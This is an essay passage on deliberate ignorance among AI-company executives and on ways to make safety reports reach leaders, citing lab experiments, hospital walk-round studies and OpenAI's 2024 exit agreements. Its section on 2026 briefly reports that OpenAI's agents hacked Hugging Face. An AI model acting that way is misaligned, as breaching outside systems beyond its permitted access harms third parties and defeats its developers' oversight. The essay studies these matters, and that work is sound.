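Fear of blame can't be the whole explanation, because participants in these games are typically anonymous. Grossman and van der Weele argue that people also stay ignorant to protect their self-image, so that they can act selfishly without thinking of themselves as selfish. Grossman and Hua cite evidence from their work that people readily look at the information when ignorance no longer provides an excuse, and that some choose ignorance even when it costs them money. The executive might avoid the test log for the same reason, even if she were certain that nobody would investigate.

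Ignorance can also protect people from others' blame, as it did in an experiment by Bartling, Engl and Weber that Grossman and Hua cite. This result supports the assumption that U is smaller than K. Grossman and Hua also warn that inattention or poor reasoning may explain a sizeable share of apparent avoidance, which is surely true of executives as well. An executive with 300 unread messages may miss an important one by accident and would be grateful for a clearer subject line, while one who is avoiding the subject would not.

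### Letting someone else decide

A leader can also distance herself from a decision by giving it to someone else. *Shooting the Messenger?* (Shalvi, Soraperra and colleagues, 2019) cites research by Bartling and Fischbacher showing that people can partly avoid responsibility for an unkind act by delegating it to an intermediary. It also cites an experiment by Coffman and Gotthard-Real in which people hurt by a selfish choice punished the decision maker less when an adviser had recommended it, even though the adviser knew no more than the decision maker. Participants also behaved more selfishly when advisers were available.

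Executives have to delegate, since nobody can read every test log at a company with thousands of employees. Delegation becomes dangerous when one person has the knowledge and another has the authority. Suppose an executive sets the release date and leaves the evaluations to a launch manager who can't change the date. If the old checkpoint later causes trouble, the manager can say that he had no power to postpone the launch, and the executive can say that he never told her there was a reason to. Both excuses may be true, but the company could remove them by giving the manager the power to postpone, or by requiring him to tell the executive about any unresolved problem before she approves the release.

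### When advisers decide what a leader hears

In the dictator game, people avoid a fact they could find out for themselves, whereas an executive usually depends on others to tell her. The experiment by Shalvi and colleagues is the closest to her situation because it put informed advisers between the decision makers and the facts.

The researchers recruited 322 people in Lyon, mostly students. In the main part of the experiment, participants worked in groups of three advisers and four decision makers for 25 rounds. In each round, a decision maker chose between €9 and €15. One of the two options, each equally likely, cancelled a €15 donation that the researchers would otherwise make to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives money to very poor families. If the €9 option cancelled it, the decision maker could take the €15 and the charity would still get its donation. If the €15 option cancelled it,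 which the researchers call bad news, the decision maker had to choose between an extra €6 for themselves and €15 for the charity.

In 80% of cases, advisers learned which option cancelled the donation. Those who knew could either pass this on, along with a photograph and the story of a possible recipient, or send a picture of a cute animal. Advisers who didn't know always sent the animal picture. A decision maker who received one therefore couldn't tell whether the adviser was hiding something, which gave advisers some deniability of their own.

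In half the sessions, a computer matched decision makers with advisers at random. In the other half, decision makers chose their advisers after seeing how often each one had sent them real information. Advisers earned €10 for every decision maker they were matched with, so they had a financial reason to be popular when decision makers could choose.

Decision makers saw bad news in about 30% of rounds. They would have seen it in about 40% if advisers had passed on everything they knew, so roughly a quarter of the bad news never reached them. About 29% of advisers passed on every piece of bad news they received, while about a quarter hid more than half of it. Hiding bad news had a large effect on the charity, because decision makers took the €15 about 40% of the time when they had seen bad news but more than 90% of the time when they had seen an animal.

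Advisers hid about as much bad news when they were competing for clients as when they were matched at random. The researchers had expected competition to increase hiding, which would have been good evidence that subordinates keep quiet to please a superior who doesn't want to know. Advisers' own preferences predicted their behaviour better than competition did. Before the main part, all participants had made similar choices for themselves. Advisers who had sought the information and chosen the donation over the extra money hid about 20% of bad news, while those who had avoided the information and put the money first hid 54%.

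Under random matching, advisers who expected more participants to avoid information hid more of it, although they earned nothing by doing so. This link almost disappeared among advisers competing for clients, but the difference between the two settings could be due to chance. Advisers may have wanted to spare people something they thought those people would rather not see, or they may have seen ignorance as normal and so felt less obliged to prevent it.

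The published version of the study, *The Social Construction of Ignorance* (2023), gives a larger role to advisers' guesses about what the decision maker wanted. It reports that advisers suppressed almost 30% of inconvenient information, because of both these guesses and their own preferences. The two versions also differ on the overall effect on behaviour. The 2019 paper found that people were about as selfish with advisers as when they controlled their own information, while the published version found them more selfish with advisers. The published version deserves more weight because it was peer reviewed, but the change between versions is a reason not to rely heavily on this finding.

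The experiment therefore suggests that some subordinates withhold reports because they guess that their leader doesn't want to know. But many would withhold them under any leader, because they themselves wouldn't want to know if they were the leader.

Decision makers also influenced what they heard by choosing their adviser. They chose the one who had recently been the most informative 45% of the time and the least informative 30% of the time. Those who had earlier avoided information and taken the money chose the most informative 27% of the time and the least informative 45% of the time. The published version estimates that about a third of decision makers avoided advisers who passed on inconvenient information. An executive could do the same without telling anyone to keep quiet. She might invite one deputy to more meetings than another because she finds his company more relaxing, and after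 a year be hearing mostly from someone who doesn't much like bad news.

In the 2019 results, assigning advisers instead of letting decision makers choose their own helped some decision makers and not others. People who had earlier avoided information cancelled the donation in about 75% of difficult cases when they chose their own adviser, compared with 61% when the computer chose. For people who had sought information, the figures were 47% and 53%, because random matching sometimes gave them an adviser who hid things. The figures for avoiders are rough, since only about 20 of them were in each setting. A company that chooses advisers for its leaders also has to consider who those advisers are, because assigning one who hides bad news to a leader who wants to hear it would clearly be a mistake.

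The laboratory sessions lasted about 75 minutes, and the advisers had no careers to protect. Losing a client cost them at most €10, whereas an employee who annoys an executive may lose a promotion. Competition might therefore encourage silence in a company even though it didn't in Lyon. The decision makers could also see each adviser's record, including how often that adviser had sent a picture of an animal. An executive normally can't see what her deputies have left out, so she may struggle to choose the candid ones even if she wants to.

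Nobody blamed the decision makers afterwards either. In the leader's rule, K and U were close to zero, and about a third of decision makers still avoided informative advisers. Executives have legal and reputational reasons for avoiding information on top of whatever motivated these students. But a cancelled €15 donation is a much smaller harm than a catastrophic failure of an AI system, in which the executive herself might be a victim. She may care far more about preventing such a failure, but she may also find it much harder to think about. The experiment can't show which effect would be stronger.

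When bad news passes through several managers, an executive can also miss most of what her staff know, even if no single manager withholds very much. If each of three managers passed on 70% of the bad news they received, only 34% would reach her (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Managers at an AI developer have professional duties that the students lacked, so they may pass on much more.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

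In May 2024, Sam Altman said publicly that he had not known about a practice in OpenAI's treatment of departing employees. Documents he had signed then led many people to doubt him. The practice determined what those employees could say about safety, although it did not concern the safety of a model.

On 17 May, Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, risked losing their vested equity. This stake in the company, which they had already earned as part of their pay, could be worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, had left without signing and expected to lose his equity.

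Altman replied on social media the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, and that the provision should never have been in any of its documents. He also wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He said the company had been correcting its exit paperwork for about a month and invited worried former employees to contact him.

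Four days later, Vox reported on leaked company documents. They included the founding papers of the company that held employees' equity, which gave OpenAI wide powers to take equity back from former employees or stop them from selling it. Altman had signed these papers in April 2023, and other senior executives had signed the exit documents. Vox also reported that OpenAI had given some departing employees only a week to sign and had resisted their requests for more time to find a lawyer.

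OpenAI apologised, and on 23 May it told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit paperwork. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where the company had made the same promise to them, and removed that promise from its standard paperwork.

Altman's signature doesn't prove that his statement was false. Chief executives sign long legal documents that they haven't read closely. He may also have known that the company had these powers without knowing that staff were using them to pressure people who were leaving. Or he may have known more than he said. The public evidence doesn't settle the matter, which is why deniability is valuable to a leader. But the documents make his ignorance a weaker excuse, because they show that he could easily have found out.

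Altman himself admitted that he should have known. In terms of the leader's rule, he was agreeing that U should be more than zero.

The case is a warning against relying on written records alone. For more than a year, the company had a document describing these powers with its chief executive's signature on it, yet by his account he didn't know what was happening. The document became useful only when somebody leaked it. The leak showed what Altman had signed, but it came too late for the people who had already given up their right to speak.

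Secrecy probably made it easier for leaders not to know. The former employees knew the practice best, but they couldn't discuss it without risking their equity. If a few of them had been free to complain publicly in 2023, Altman would have had to deal with it then or give a reason other than ignorance for not doing so.

### Making leaders hear

A company can try to remove deniability by writing problems down, requiring someone to brief the leader on them, or both. The numbers from the leader's rule show why it may need both. Suppose the chance of proof, d, is 0.25 when nothing is in writing and 1 when there is a record of the briefing.

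| | The executive can avoid hearing | Someone must brief her |
|---|---|---|
| No written record | She stays ignorant, at a cost of 5 | She knows but does nothing, at a cost of 8.75 |
| Written record | She stays ignorant, at a cost of 5 | She fixes the problem, at a cost of 10 |

A written record doesn't help if a leader can avoid reading it, because she is still better off not looking. A briefing without a record tells her about the problem, but she can ignore it and later deny having heard. She fixes the problem only when she has to hear about it and can't deny it later. This is also the worst outcome for her, so she is unlikely to volunteer for it, and the requirement has to come from the board or the law. SB 53, for example, requires that reports be shared with officers and directors every quarter.

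The evidence that people avoid information less when others can force it on them comes from laboratories. Lind, Nyborg and Pauls (2018), in *Save the planet or close your eyes?*, adapted the dictator game to test whether people avoid learning about the environmental consequences of their choices. As Shalvi and colleagues describe the study, some participants could force the information on decision makers who had declined it, and this led more decision makers to look for themselves. A leader who expects to hear about a problem anyway gains little by avoiding the information. But Grossman and Hua note that people sometimes avoid information even when someone present might inform them.

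The random matching in Lyon was also a mild way of forcing information on decision makers, who couldn't avoid a candid adviser. It seemed to make the avoiders less selfish, although some of them still took the money after seeing the bad news. A briefing can likewise make a problem harder for an executive to ignore without making her care about it.

Someone also has to collect the facts before anyone can brief the executive. *Institutions Promoting or Countering Deliberate Ignorance*, a chapter in a book on choosing not to know, suggests that policymakers could require organisations to collect data and could remove barriers to its flow. This would take little work in the engineer's case. Before each release, a developer could require a one-page summary listing the model version used in each safety test, the version about to be released, and any open concerns. The executive would sign it and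 explain her decision in a sentence. The mismatch would then appear as two different version numbers on the same page, and nobody would have to accuse the evaluations team of anything.

The tone of the summary may matter too. Vu warns that moralistic language threatens people's self-image and may encourage them to avoid information, although she says this needs more systematic testing. An executive would probably find "we tested a checkpoint from three weeks ago" easier to take in and more useful than "we are about to mislead the public".

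The page's reliability depends on who fills it in. If the launch manager writes it, he is in the same position as the advisers in Lyon and can leave out whatever he would rather not discuss. Software could copy the version numbers from the test logs, and someone with no responsibility for the release date could list the open concerns. The page also has to stay short, because an executive who receives 400 pages the night before a launch can later say she never reached the relevant one, and people will probably believe her.

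### If the conversation moves off the record

A serious objection is that people who know their words may be used against them will stop writing things down. Executives can telephone instead of emailing, or write so that only the recipient will understand. In a study quoted by Shalvi and colleagues, Simon named "calculated ambiguity" and deliberate ignorance among the most striking features of the wrongdoing in the Watergate and Enron scandals.

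Suppose the launch manager tells the executive in the corridor that the cybersecurity test is out of date. The next day he writes to her, "The cyber evals are where we left them yesterday." She understands that nobody has rerun the test, but a director or a judge reading the message a year later would see a routine update. Even a complete archive of the company's email would not prove that she knew. The value of d in the leader's rule falls back to 0.25, so she again has a reason to do nothing.

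The engineer could suffer too. She can now ask in a group chat whether anyone else thinks the version number looks odd. If the company's lawyers start treating every such message as possible evidence, managers may discourage these questions, and the company would lose an easy way to find mistakes.

The objection is convincing against a policy of recording everything, but much weaker against requiring someone to write down a short list of facts before a release. The launch manager cannot easily be vague about which version of a model the company tested, because he has to give a number, and anyone with access to the log can expose a false one. He has much more room to be vague about whether three weeks of further training made the model dangerous. A required summary would therefore catch the engineer's mismatch more reliably than it would settle a disagreement about risk. The company could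 keep formal records for the decision and leave informal discussion unrecorded.

The board can also make unrecorded conversations less useful by telling executives in advance that it will hold them responsible for everything on the one-page summary, whether or not they read it. For those facts, U would be as high as K. In the example, the executive would lose 10 by fixing the problem and 20 by leaving it alone. The 20 would be the same whether she knew about the problem, didn't know, or knew and could deny it, so she would gain nothing from a private chat in the corridor.

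This works only if the list is limited to facts she could reasonably have learned. An executive who faces full blame for anything any employee knew may demand copies of every report and have no time to read them, or delay harmless releases to protect herself. It would also be unfair to blame her for a problem nobody had noticed. But she can check a version number in a few seconds, and if she knows she will have to answer for it whether or not she checked, she has a good reason to look before she signs off on Friday.

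## What happens when leaders visibly attend to safety

Many safety problems don't fit on a one-page summary, and an executive will hear about those only if staff think it is worth telling her. Whether they do depends partly on how they have seen her respond to earlier problems. Most of the evidence on visible leadership attention comes from hospitals, where senior managers visit wards to ask nurses what might harm a patient. These visits became popular before anyone had tested them properly, and the better studies have had disappointing results.

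### Saying, asking, being there and acting

An executive can tell staff that safety matters or ask them what problems they see. She can also spend time where they work, for instance by sitting with the evaluations team while it runs a test, or act on what she hears and tell staff what she did. Companies often combine all of these in one programme, but each would have a different effect on an engineer's decision whether to report a problem.

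An executive who intended to ignore every report could easily say that safety matters, so the engineer learns little from such a statement about p, the chance that her report changes something. A promise that nobody will suffer for an honest report could lower q, her estimate of the chance of retaliation, but only if she believes it.

When an executive asks staff about problems, reporting takes less effort, because an engineer no longer has to find the right channel or decide whether her concern is serious enough for it. If the executive asks about anything odd, and not just proven faults, the engineer may also worry less about lacking solid data.

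Being present also helps because people showing a visitor their work mention things they would never put in a ticket, and the executive can see for herself how easily someone could load the wrong checkpoint. But everyone can see who talks to her, and q might go up if the engineer's manager is standing beside them.

Acting on reports and telling staff about it should have the largest effect on p. The engineer can't observe p, so she estimates it from what happened to other people's reports. Suppose she remembers ten, one of which led to a change, and estimates p at 0.1. The executive then asks for more reports, and five colleagues each submit one. In the earlier example of a named report, the left side of the reporter's rule was 100 times p and the right side was 25.

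| What the executive does | Changes the engineer knows of | p | Left side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks for reports | 1 of 10 | 0.10 | 10 | Silence |
| Asks, acts on three of the five and tells staff | 4 of 15 | 0.27 | 27 | Report |
| Asks, acts on three but tells nobody | 1 of 15 | 0.07 | 7 | Silence |
| Asks and does nothing | 1 of 15 | 0.07 | 7 | Silence |

The numbers are again arbitrary, but they show how asking could backfire. If an executive asks for problems and then does nothing, the engineer is left less hopeful than if the executive had never asked. The same happens if the executive quietly fixes three of them, because the engineer doesn't know they were fixed. Even if the request made reporting effortless, the right side would fall only to 20, and she would still stay silent unless p rose above 0.2.

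### Walk rounds in one hospital

In a walk round, an executive visits a hospital unit, asks staff about risks to patients and is supposed to follow up on the answers. In *The effect of executive walk rounds on nurse safety climate attitudes*, Thomas, Sexton and colleagues (2005) tested walk rounds at a 711-bed teaching hospital. They randomly chose 11 units to receive rounds and left 12 others without them. Six vice presidents and assistant vice presidents visited units they supervised about once every four weeks, for three visits.

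Each session lasted 30 to 60 minutes. The executive began by saying that safety was a priority, that comments would stay confidential and that the hospital would not hold anyone accountable for revealing an error or voicing a concern. The executive then asked questions, such as whether there had been any near misses and what was likely to harm the next patient. At the end, the executive asked everyone present to tell two absent colleagues about the discussion.

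The researchers sorted the problems that staff raised into 12 themes, including illegible medication orders and beds with faulty wheel locks. The hospital addressed eight of the themes before the follow-up survey, mostly with fairly minor changes, and told staff about the changes at meetings. The programme therefore included all four kinds of attention, though not much of any.

The visits made no detectable difference to the units as a whole. On a 100-point scale of attitudes to safety, nurses in the visited units averaged 78.3 afterwards, compared with 77.9 for nurses in the other units. The visits had no detectable effect on other staff either.

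They nevertheless concluded that rounds improve the attitudes of nurses who attend them. The 85 nurses in visited units who remembered attending scored 81.0 on average, compared with 74.9 for 198 nurses in the other units who had not attended any. Of those who attended, 77% agreed that management would act on their safety suggestions, versus 61% of the comparison group. If the rounds caused this difference, they had the effect a company would want, because the question is very close to asking nurses about p.

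Unfortunately, the researchers randomised units, not individual nurses. The rounds took place only during the day, so nurses on night shifts mostly missed them, and others were too busy or chose not to go. Another reason for doubt is that nurses who attended were also more satisfied with the availability of senior doctors (81%, against 66%), although doctors took no part in the rounds and a vice president's visit is unlikely to have made them easier to find. Nurses who work during the day probably see more of senior doctors, and may be more satisfied with their leaders for a similar reason.

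The trial doesn't rule out a benefit to the nurses who attended the visits, either. They made up about a third of the nurses who answered the survey in the visited units. If attending raised a nurse's score by six points and had no effect on anyone else, the unit's average would rise by only two, and a trial with 23 units could easily miss that. But an executive who makes a few visits usually hopes to influence people who weren't there. At an AI developer, the person who notices the mismatched version number may well have missed the executive's visit.

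### Whether staff hear back

Rounds may work better when staff learn what resulted from them. *Providing feedback following Leadership WalkRounds is associated with better patient safety culture* (Sexton, Adair and colleagues, 2017) draws on a survey of staff at 31 hospitals, conducted through a Michigan hospital association. The survey received 16,797 replies, a response rate of 70%. About a third of respondents had taken part in rounds, and about a quarter had taken part in rounds with feedback.

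The researchers then compared 829 work settings, such as intensive care units and laboratories, by how many of their staff had received feedback. The quarter of settings with the most feedback scored higher on safety culture than the quarter with the least. Depending on the aspect of culture, the gap was between 0.34 and 0.84 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary, so these gaps range from fairly small to large.)

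Sexton and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether feedback caused the better scores. A well-run unit would probably hold rounds, tell staff the results and have a good safety culture even if the feedback had no effect. The same people answered both sets of questions, and a nurse who likes her workplace may remember feedback that an unhappy colleague has forgotten. Some of the researchers worked for the company that administered the survey, which is another reason to want an independent trial.

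The survey also can't separate the benefit of reducing risks from the benefit of telling staff about it. Respondents said whether they had received feedback about risks "that were reduced as a result of" rounds, so a nurse could say yes only if a risk had been reduced and someone had told her. A company therefore can't conclude from the survey that a newsletter about safety reports would help.

Other surveys have found a similar pattern. *High performing hospitals*, a review of research on successful hospitals, describes a study of 706 hospital units by Schwendimann and colleagues. Units where at least 60% of staff had experienced a round had a better safety climate, and their staff reported more feedback. *A checklist for patient safety rounds at the care pathway level* cites a review of eight studies of rounds. All eight reported some improvement in safety culture or staff perceptions,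 but the review found no evidence of lower safety risks or better results for patients.

Hospitals that keep doing rounds may also be the ones where rounds go well. *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around* (Tucker and Singer, 2013) describes an earlier study in which only two of the seven hospitals that started a programme kept it up for three years. Staff perceptions improved at those two, but the study didn't report what happened at the other five. In another study, at one US veterans' hospital, the safety climate got worse on the two units that had rounds and stayed the same or improved on two that didn't.

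### Visits that made nurses more pessimistic

Tucker and Singer tested visits on a much larger scale. They randomly chose 24 of 92 randomly selected US hospitals to run an 18-month programme, which 20 completed. Senior managers, including chief executives, each spent 30 minutes to two hours watching people work in a unit. They also held informal meetings where staff could discuss safety. Afterwards they met the unit's manager and some of its staff to decide how to address the problems they had found.

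Tucker and Singer then asked nurses to rate, from 1 to 5, whether quality and safety were improving. The average rating fell from 3.78 to 3.69 in the 56 visited units and stayed at about 3.8 in 138 similar units at hospitals without the programme. After allowing for differences such as hospital size and low starting scores, they estimated that the programme had lowered the rating by 0.17 points, a small but statistically significant effect.

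The managers visited 91% of the units, and the average unit identified 19 problems and took action on 11, so they hadn't simply neglected the programme. The trouble may have come from the eight problems that units didn't act on. In Harvard School of Public Health's *‘Management by Walking Around’ programs in hospitals may do more harm than good* (2014), Tucker said that visits can backfire when managers don't meet the expectations they have raised.

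Some of the units that declined most fit her explanation. In one emergency department, staff told managers that police were bringing in dangerous patients when only two people were on duty at night. Before anyone could work on a problem there, an outside group such as the hospital's patient safety committee had to validate it. The hospital's safety officer said the programme made people more aware of problems, and this became "a bone of contention" if they then saw no solutions. The department's rating fell from 4.3 to 2.0. At another hospital, a manager spent an entire safety meeting asking staff to rank their problems, which left no time to discuss solutions. That unit solved none of the problems it identified.

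The units that gained differed from the others in solving a larger share of easy problems, meaning those that staff could fix within 30 days, and in having senior managers take responsibility for making sure problems were solved. In one successful unit, the medication room was too small for two nurses to work in at once. Managers watched them try, discussed it with staff and moved the work to a bigger room. The unit's rating rose from 3.6 to 4.7.

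Tucker and Singer write that a typical difference between units in easy problems solved was associated with a gain of 1.0 point, and a typical difference in senior responsibility with a gain of 0.79, but their regression tables imply gains of only about 0.27 and 0.18. They didn't randomise either practice, so senior managers may have preferred to take on problems in units that were already doing well. Only 24 units supplied the information needed to study easy problems. The most dramatic examples deserve particular caution because the survey reached only a handful of nurses in a typical unit, so one or two unhappy people could change a unit's score a lot.

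The average result may also have a more favorable explanation. A nurse who has spent a year helping managers list hazards may judge her hospital more harshly even if it has become safer. Tucker and Singer couldn't check this against the hospitals' incident records because the hospitals wouldn't share them. But a nurse who thinks nothing is improving probably expects her next report to achieve little, whether or not she is right.

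### Easy problems and important ones

Tucker and Singer found no benefit from concentrating on the most serious problems. They suggest that hospitals have many problems of roughly similar importance, so solving lots of small ones does more good than searching for the worst. They add that the same may be true of software companies.

Fixing the easy problems first seems wrong for the most serious risks from AI. A flawed test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon could matter more than a hundred broken dashboards. An executive who fixed the dashboards but put off fixing the test because it was difficult might earn her staff's gratitude while the model remained dangerous.

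Easy problems can be important, however. The engineer's mismatch takes a minute to confirm, and the company already knows how to run the test. Fixing small things quickly also takes little effort and shows staff that the company acts on reports before one of them has something harder to say. An executive could deal with the easy problems within a week and assign each difficult one to a named senior person, with a date by which that person will tell staff what the company has decided.

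Tucker and Singer also advise organisations to work on the problems they already know about instead of collecting more reports. An AI developer can't fully follow this advice, since the most dangerous problem may be one that only one employee has noticed. But it can postpone a release while it fixes known problems, whereas a hospital can't stop accepting patients to do the same.

### Reporting systems without consequences

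A company can also show attention by setting up a formal channel, but staff can't tell from its existence what will happen to a report. Krügel and Uhl (2023) studied this in a laboratory in *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire*. Participants played ten rounds in groups of three. In each round, a player could take a safe option worth 100 units or a risky one normally worth 150. Each risky choice carried a 0.3% chance of wiping out everything the group had earned. The risky option stood for misconduct that benefits one employee but harms the whole company if an outsider discovers it.

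In some groups, players could report anyone who had taken the risky option. Reporting was anonymous and cost the reporter 10 units. A reported player had a 50% chance of losing the extra 50 units. Krügel and Uhl chose this weak penalty because surveys show that many employees expect their companies to respond to misconduct mildly or not at all. Almost nobody reported, and players took the risky option more often than in groups with no reporting system. When punishment was severe and certain, players did report, and misconduct dropped substantially.

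The low rate of reporting in the weak version isn't very surprising. A player who always chose the safe option would earn 1,000 units in total, so a colleague's risky choice cost her 3 units on average, or 0.3% of that total. Reporting it cost her 10 and didn't cancel the risk already taken. She could gain from reporting only if it discouraged several later risky choices, and the penalty was too weak to make that likely.

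More surprisingly, the weak system made behaviour worse. Krügel and Uhl suggest that it crowded out people's own motivation to behave well. Players may have felt that the reporting system was now responsible for preventing misconduct, or taken the small penalty as a sign that the risky option wasn't very bad. Either reaction could occur at an AI developer that announces a hotline and then does little with it. But the sums were small, and each risky choice increased the group's expected earnings, so employees may think differently about a choice that endangers the public.

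A company shouldn't respond to this experiment by punishing everyone named in a safety report. Severe punishment may be right for someone who deliberately hides a failed test, but punishing the evaluator who accidentally loaded an old checkpoint would only add a reason to keep quiet. The engineer wants the company to rerun the test, not to punish anyone. For most safety concerns, a proper consequence is one that affects the model, such as a delayed release or restricted use.

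Some companies don't even have a working reporting channel. Krügel and Uhl cite a field study by Soltes (2020), who tried to report alleged misconduct at almost 250 firms. In a fifth of cases he met at least one obstacle, such as an email that bounced or a disconnected phone line. One person who answered didn't know that the number was the whistleblowing hotline. An executive who wants to show that she takes reporting seriously could start by submitting a harmless test report to her own company's channel and checking whether she gets a proper response.

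### What staff tell a visiting leader

These studies don't directly measure what an AI developer wants to know. The hospital researchers measured opinions, mostly nurses', and none of them showed that staff reported more problems through ordinary channels after leaders began to visit. Krügel and Uhl observed real reports, but in their study no leader visited anyone or asked for reports.

Staff may also choose what to tell a leader who asks in person. None of the 12 themes in the study by Thomas and colleagues was about the executives' own decisions. Nurses wanted better supervision of junior doctors, suitable equipment for overweight patients and beds with working brakes. These may have been their main worries, or the short labels may hide some criticism of management. But a nurse talking to the vice president who supervises her unit has good reason to mention the brakes before the staffing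 budget. Similarly, the engineer could easily tell a visiting executive about a version number but would find it much harder to say that the executive had set the release date too early.

A visit can also turn into an inspection of the staff. In one emergency department in Tucker and Singer's trial, 13 of the 22 listed problems were managers' own findings, such as nurses not washing their hands, and nine of the solutions were to "educate staff". Nurses' ratings there fell by a third. Managers may not realise how they come across. *The long way ahead to achieve an effective patient safety culture*, an interview study, describes managers who mostly believed they gave safety proper emphasis on their rounds, while nurses' reactions suggested otherwise.

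Staff respond to visits when they know what the visitor wants. Martinez-Jerez, Casas-Arce and Moran (2019), in *Motivating through Managing by Walking Around*, ran a field experiment at a Latin American bank and found that branches' sales productivity rose by about 10% around a manager's visits. The study measured sales rather than safety reporting, and a gain around a visit doesn't show how long the effect lasts. Still, the result suggests that leaders should be careful about what they appear to prioritize. If an executive asks the evaluations team about safety for five minutes and about the schedule for twenty, her visit may speed up the launch without increasing safety reporting.

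Signals from their own manager could matter more to staff than any of this, because they see that person every day. Tucker and Singer cite Zohar and Luria (2003), among others, for the idea that employees try harder to improve things when they believe their leaders value improvement. An executive's speech can't do much to strengthen that belief if an engineer's manager sighs whenever she mentions a test. The executive might do more good by asking the manager, in front of the team, which problems its members have raised this month and what he has done about them.

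### When a leader can't explain what she did

Telling staff what came of a report is sometimes difficult. The result of a rerun test might reveal a security weakness, or the report might have led to action against a colleague. The executive may then have good reasons to say nothing, but the engineer will hear nothing and will not know why.

Columbia Business School describes three studies of leaders' secrecy by Michael Slepian, Ke Michael Mai and Yating Wang. In the first two, participants did a simulated work task for a supervisor who either withheld information or communicated openly. The third covered 364 employees and 77 supervisors at a marketing consultancy. Employees who felt their leaders were keeping secrets could take it as a breach of trust and became less willing to do more than their jobs required. People who tend to distrust others reacted more strongly. The researchers suggest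 that such employees may also be less likely to speak up about problems.

Slepian advises explaining what has to stay secret and why. The executive could tell the engineer, "We reran the test on the right version and moved the release by four days. I can't share the score, because it would show people how to attack the model." This reveals almost nothing, and the engineer learns that her report changed something.

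OpenAI's explanation for dismissing three safety researchers in October 2026 gave its remaining staff much less guidance. The company cited a further breach of trust but didn't say what it was, so an employee who worked with outside evaluators couldn't tell which conduct to avoid and might decide to avoid such work altogether.

### What executives told AI staff in 2026

Executives at AI developers gave safety a lot of public attention in September 2026. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, staff at several companies urged their leaders to pause development. The Irish Times, citing two people who were there, reports that Sam Altman told an OpenAI staff meeting that week that the company was willing to slow down alongside rival labs. He also hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become normal until there were widely recognised safety standards. That Saturday, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published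 a 3,800-word essay calling for slower improvement in AI capabilities. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with it, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported it.

An employee could reasonably find these replies encouraging, but they were mostly statements, and Altman said OpenAI would slow down on the condition that its rivals did too. Two people with knowledge of the matter said the companies feared that an agreement to pause together might break antitrust law. OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning to go public within a year, which gave them a strong financial reason to keep going. Staff therefore had grounds to wonder how much would change. The engineer could not learn from the essay or Altman's reported remarks what would happen if she found a problem in a test the following week.

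Companies also took some action after the July incidents. Anthropic searched its old test transcripts. The search missed one case, but it is a good example of leaders looking for problems and letting staff see the results. When the METR team arrived at Anthropic in October, staff had someone new to talk to.

The published rules for reporting changed less. OpenAI's longer policy and Anthropic's wider choice of recipients were in force before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Neither company appears to have announced a change to its reporting channel in response to the July incidents, though either may have made one internally.

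If one of these companies received more internal safety reports in September than in June, the executives' statements might have encouraged staff to speak up. But staff had also watched colleagues criticise their employers in public without losing their jobs, and had read about the Hugging Face hack for weeks. They may also have had more problems to report. If the number then fell in October, the cause could be fear after OpenAI's dismissals or a successful effort to fix faulty tests. The companies haven't published the figures, and the figures alone wouldn't show why reporting changed.

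The evidence lacks a comparison group of similar staff whose leaders behaved differently. Tucker and Singer could attribute the decline in their visited units to the programme only because they had also surveyed units without it. On its own, that decline was too small to distinguish from chance. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic wouldn't solve the problem, because the two companies differ in too many other ways and both had a very unusual autumn.

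An AI developer could compare teams that an executive has visited with teams she hasn't, fairly and without much trouble. She can't visit every team at once, so she could draw lots to decide which ones she visits this quarter and which wait. The waiting teams would hear about the visits from friends, which would make any difference harder to detect. She should also visit only as many teams as she and her deputies can properly help, even if that is only four a month.

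## When colleagues can see who speaks up

When an executive visits a team, everyone in the room can see who talks to her. A company could also deliberately make reporting visible, for example by thanking people by name at a staff meeting or posting a monthly list of those who have reported problems. Such measures are observable prosocial nudges, meaning prompts to act for others' benefit where colleagues or leaders can see who responds. They rely on image concern, the wish to be seen, by others or by oneself, as a good or competent person. Whether they would help at an AI developer depends on what colleagues conclude when an engineer reports a faulty test. Some may think she cares about safety, and others that she is disloyal or showing off.

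### What an audience concludes

Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, analyse good deeds as signals of character. They note that fewer than 1% of charitable donations are typically anonymous, although people admire anonymous donations most. In their model, someone who does an amount a of a good deed gets a payoff of

(va + vy·y)a − C(a) + x[γa·E(va) − γy·E(vy)]

The terms outside the square brackets would matter to her even if nobody were watching. va is how much she cares about the deed itself, vy is how much she wants money, y is the payment for each unit of the deed, and C(a) is the burden of doing it. The terms inside the brackets describe her reputation. Observers can't see her motives, so they guess at them from what she did and what it paid. E(va) and E(vy) are their guesses at va and vy, and γa and γy measure how much each guess matters to her. x is visibility,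 which rises when more people are likely to hear about the deed or will remember it for longer.

Payment makes a good deed harder to interpret, because someone may have done it for the money. If generosity and greed are unrelated, the credit she gets for caring shrinks by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 + y²σy²/σa²)

where σa and σy measure how much people differ in generosity and in greed. With no payment the factor is 1. If the payment is large enough for differences in greed to affect behaviour as much as differences in generosity do, the factor is a half. Doubling that payment reduces it to a fifth.

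Bénabou and Tirole think this may explain an experiment by Mellström and Johannesson, who asked 238 people to join a blood donor programme. Among women, 52% agreed when offered no payment, 30% when offered about $7, and 53% when they could give the $7 to a charity. Among men, the payment made no statistically significant difference. The explanation requires women to care more than men about looking compassionate, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't test whether they do.

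Publicity can also cast doubt on a person's motives. Some people want admiration more than others do, so when an engineer announces a safety problem at a company-wide meeting, her colleagues may wonder whether she wanted applause. According to Bénabou and Tirole, greater visibility generally encourages good deeds, but this suspicion limits how much public praise can achieve. They also point out that people judge themselves by their past actions. An engineer who reports a problem anonymously can therefore still think better of herself.

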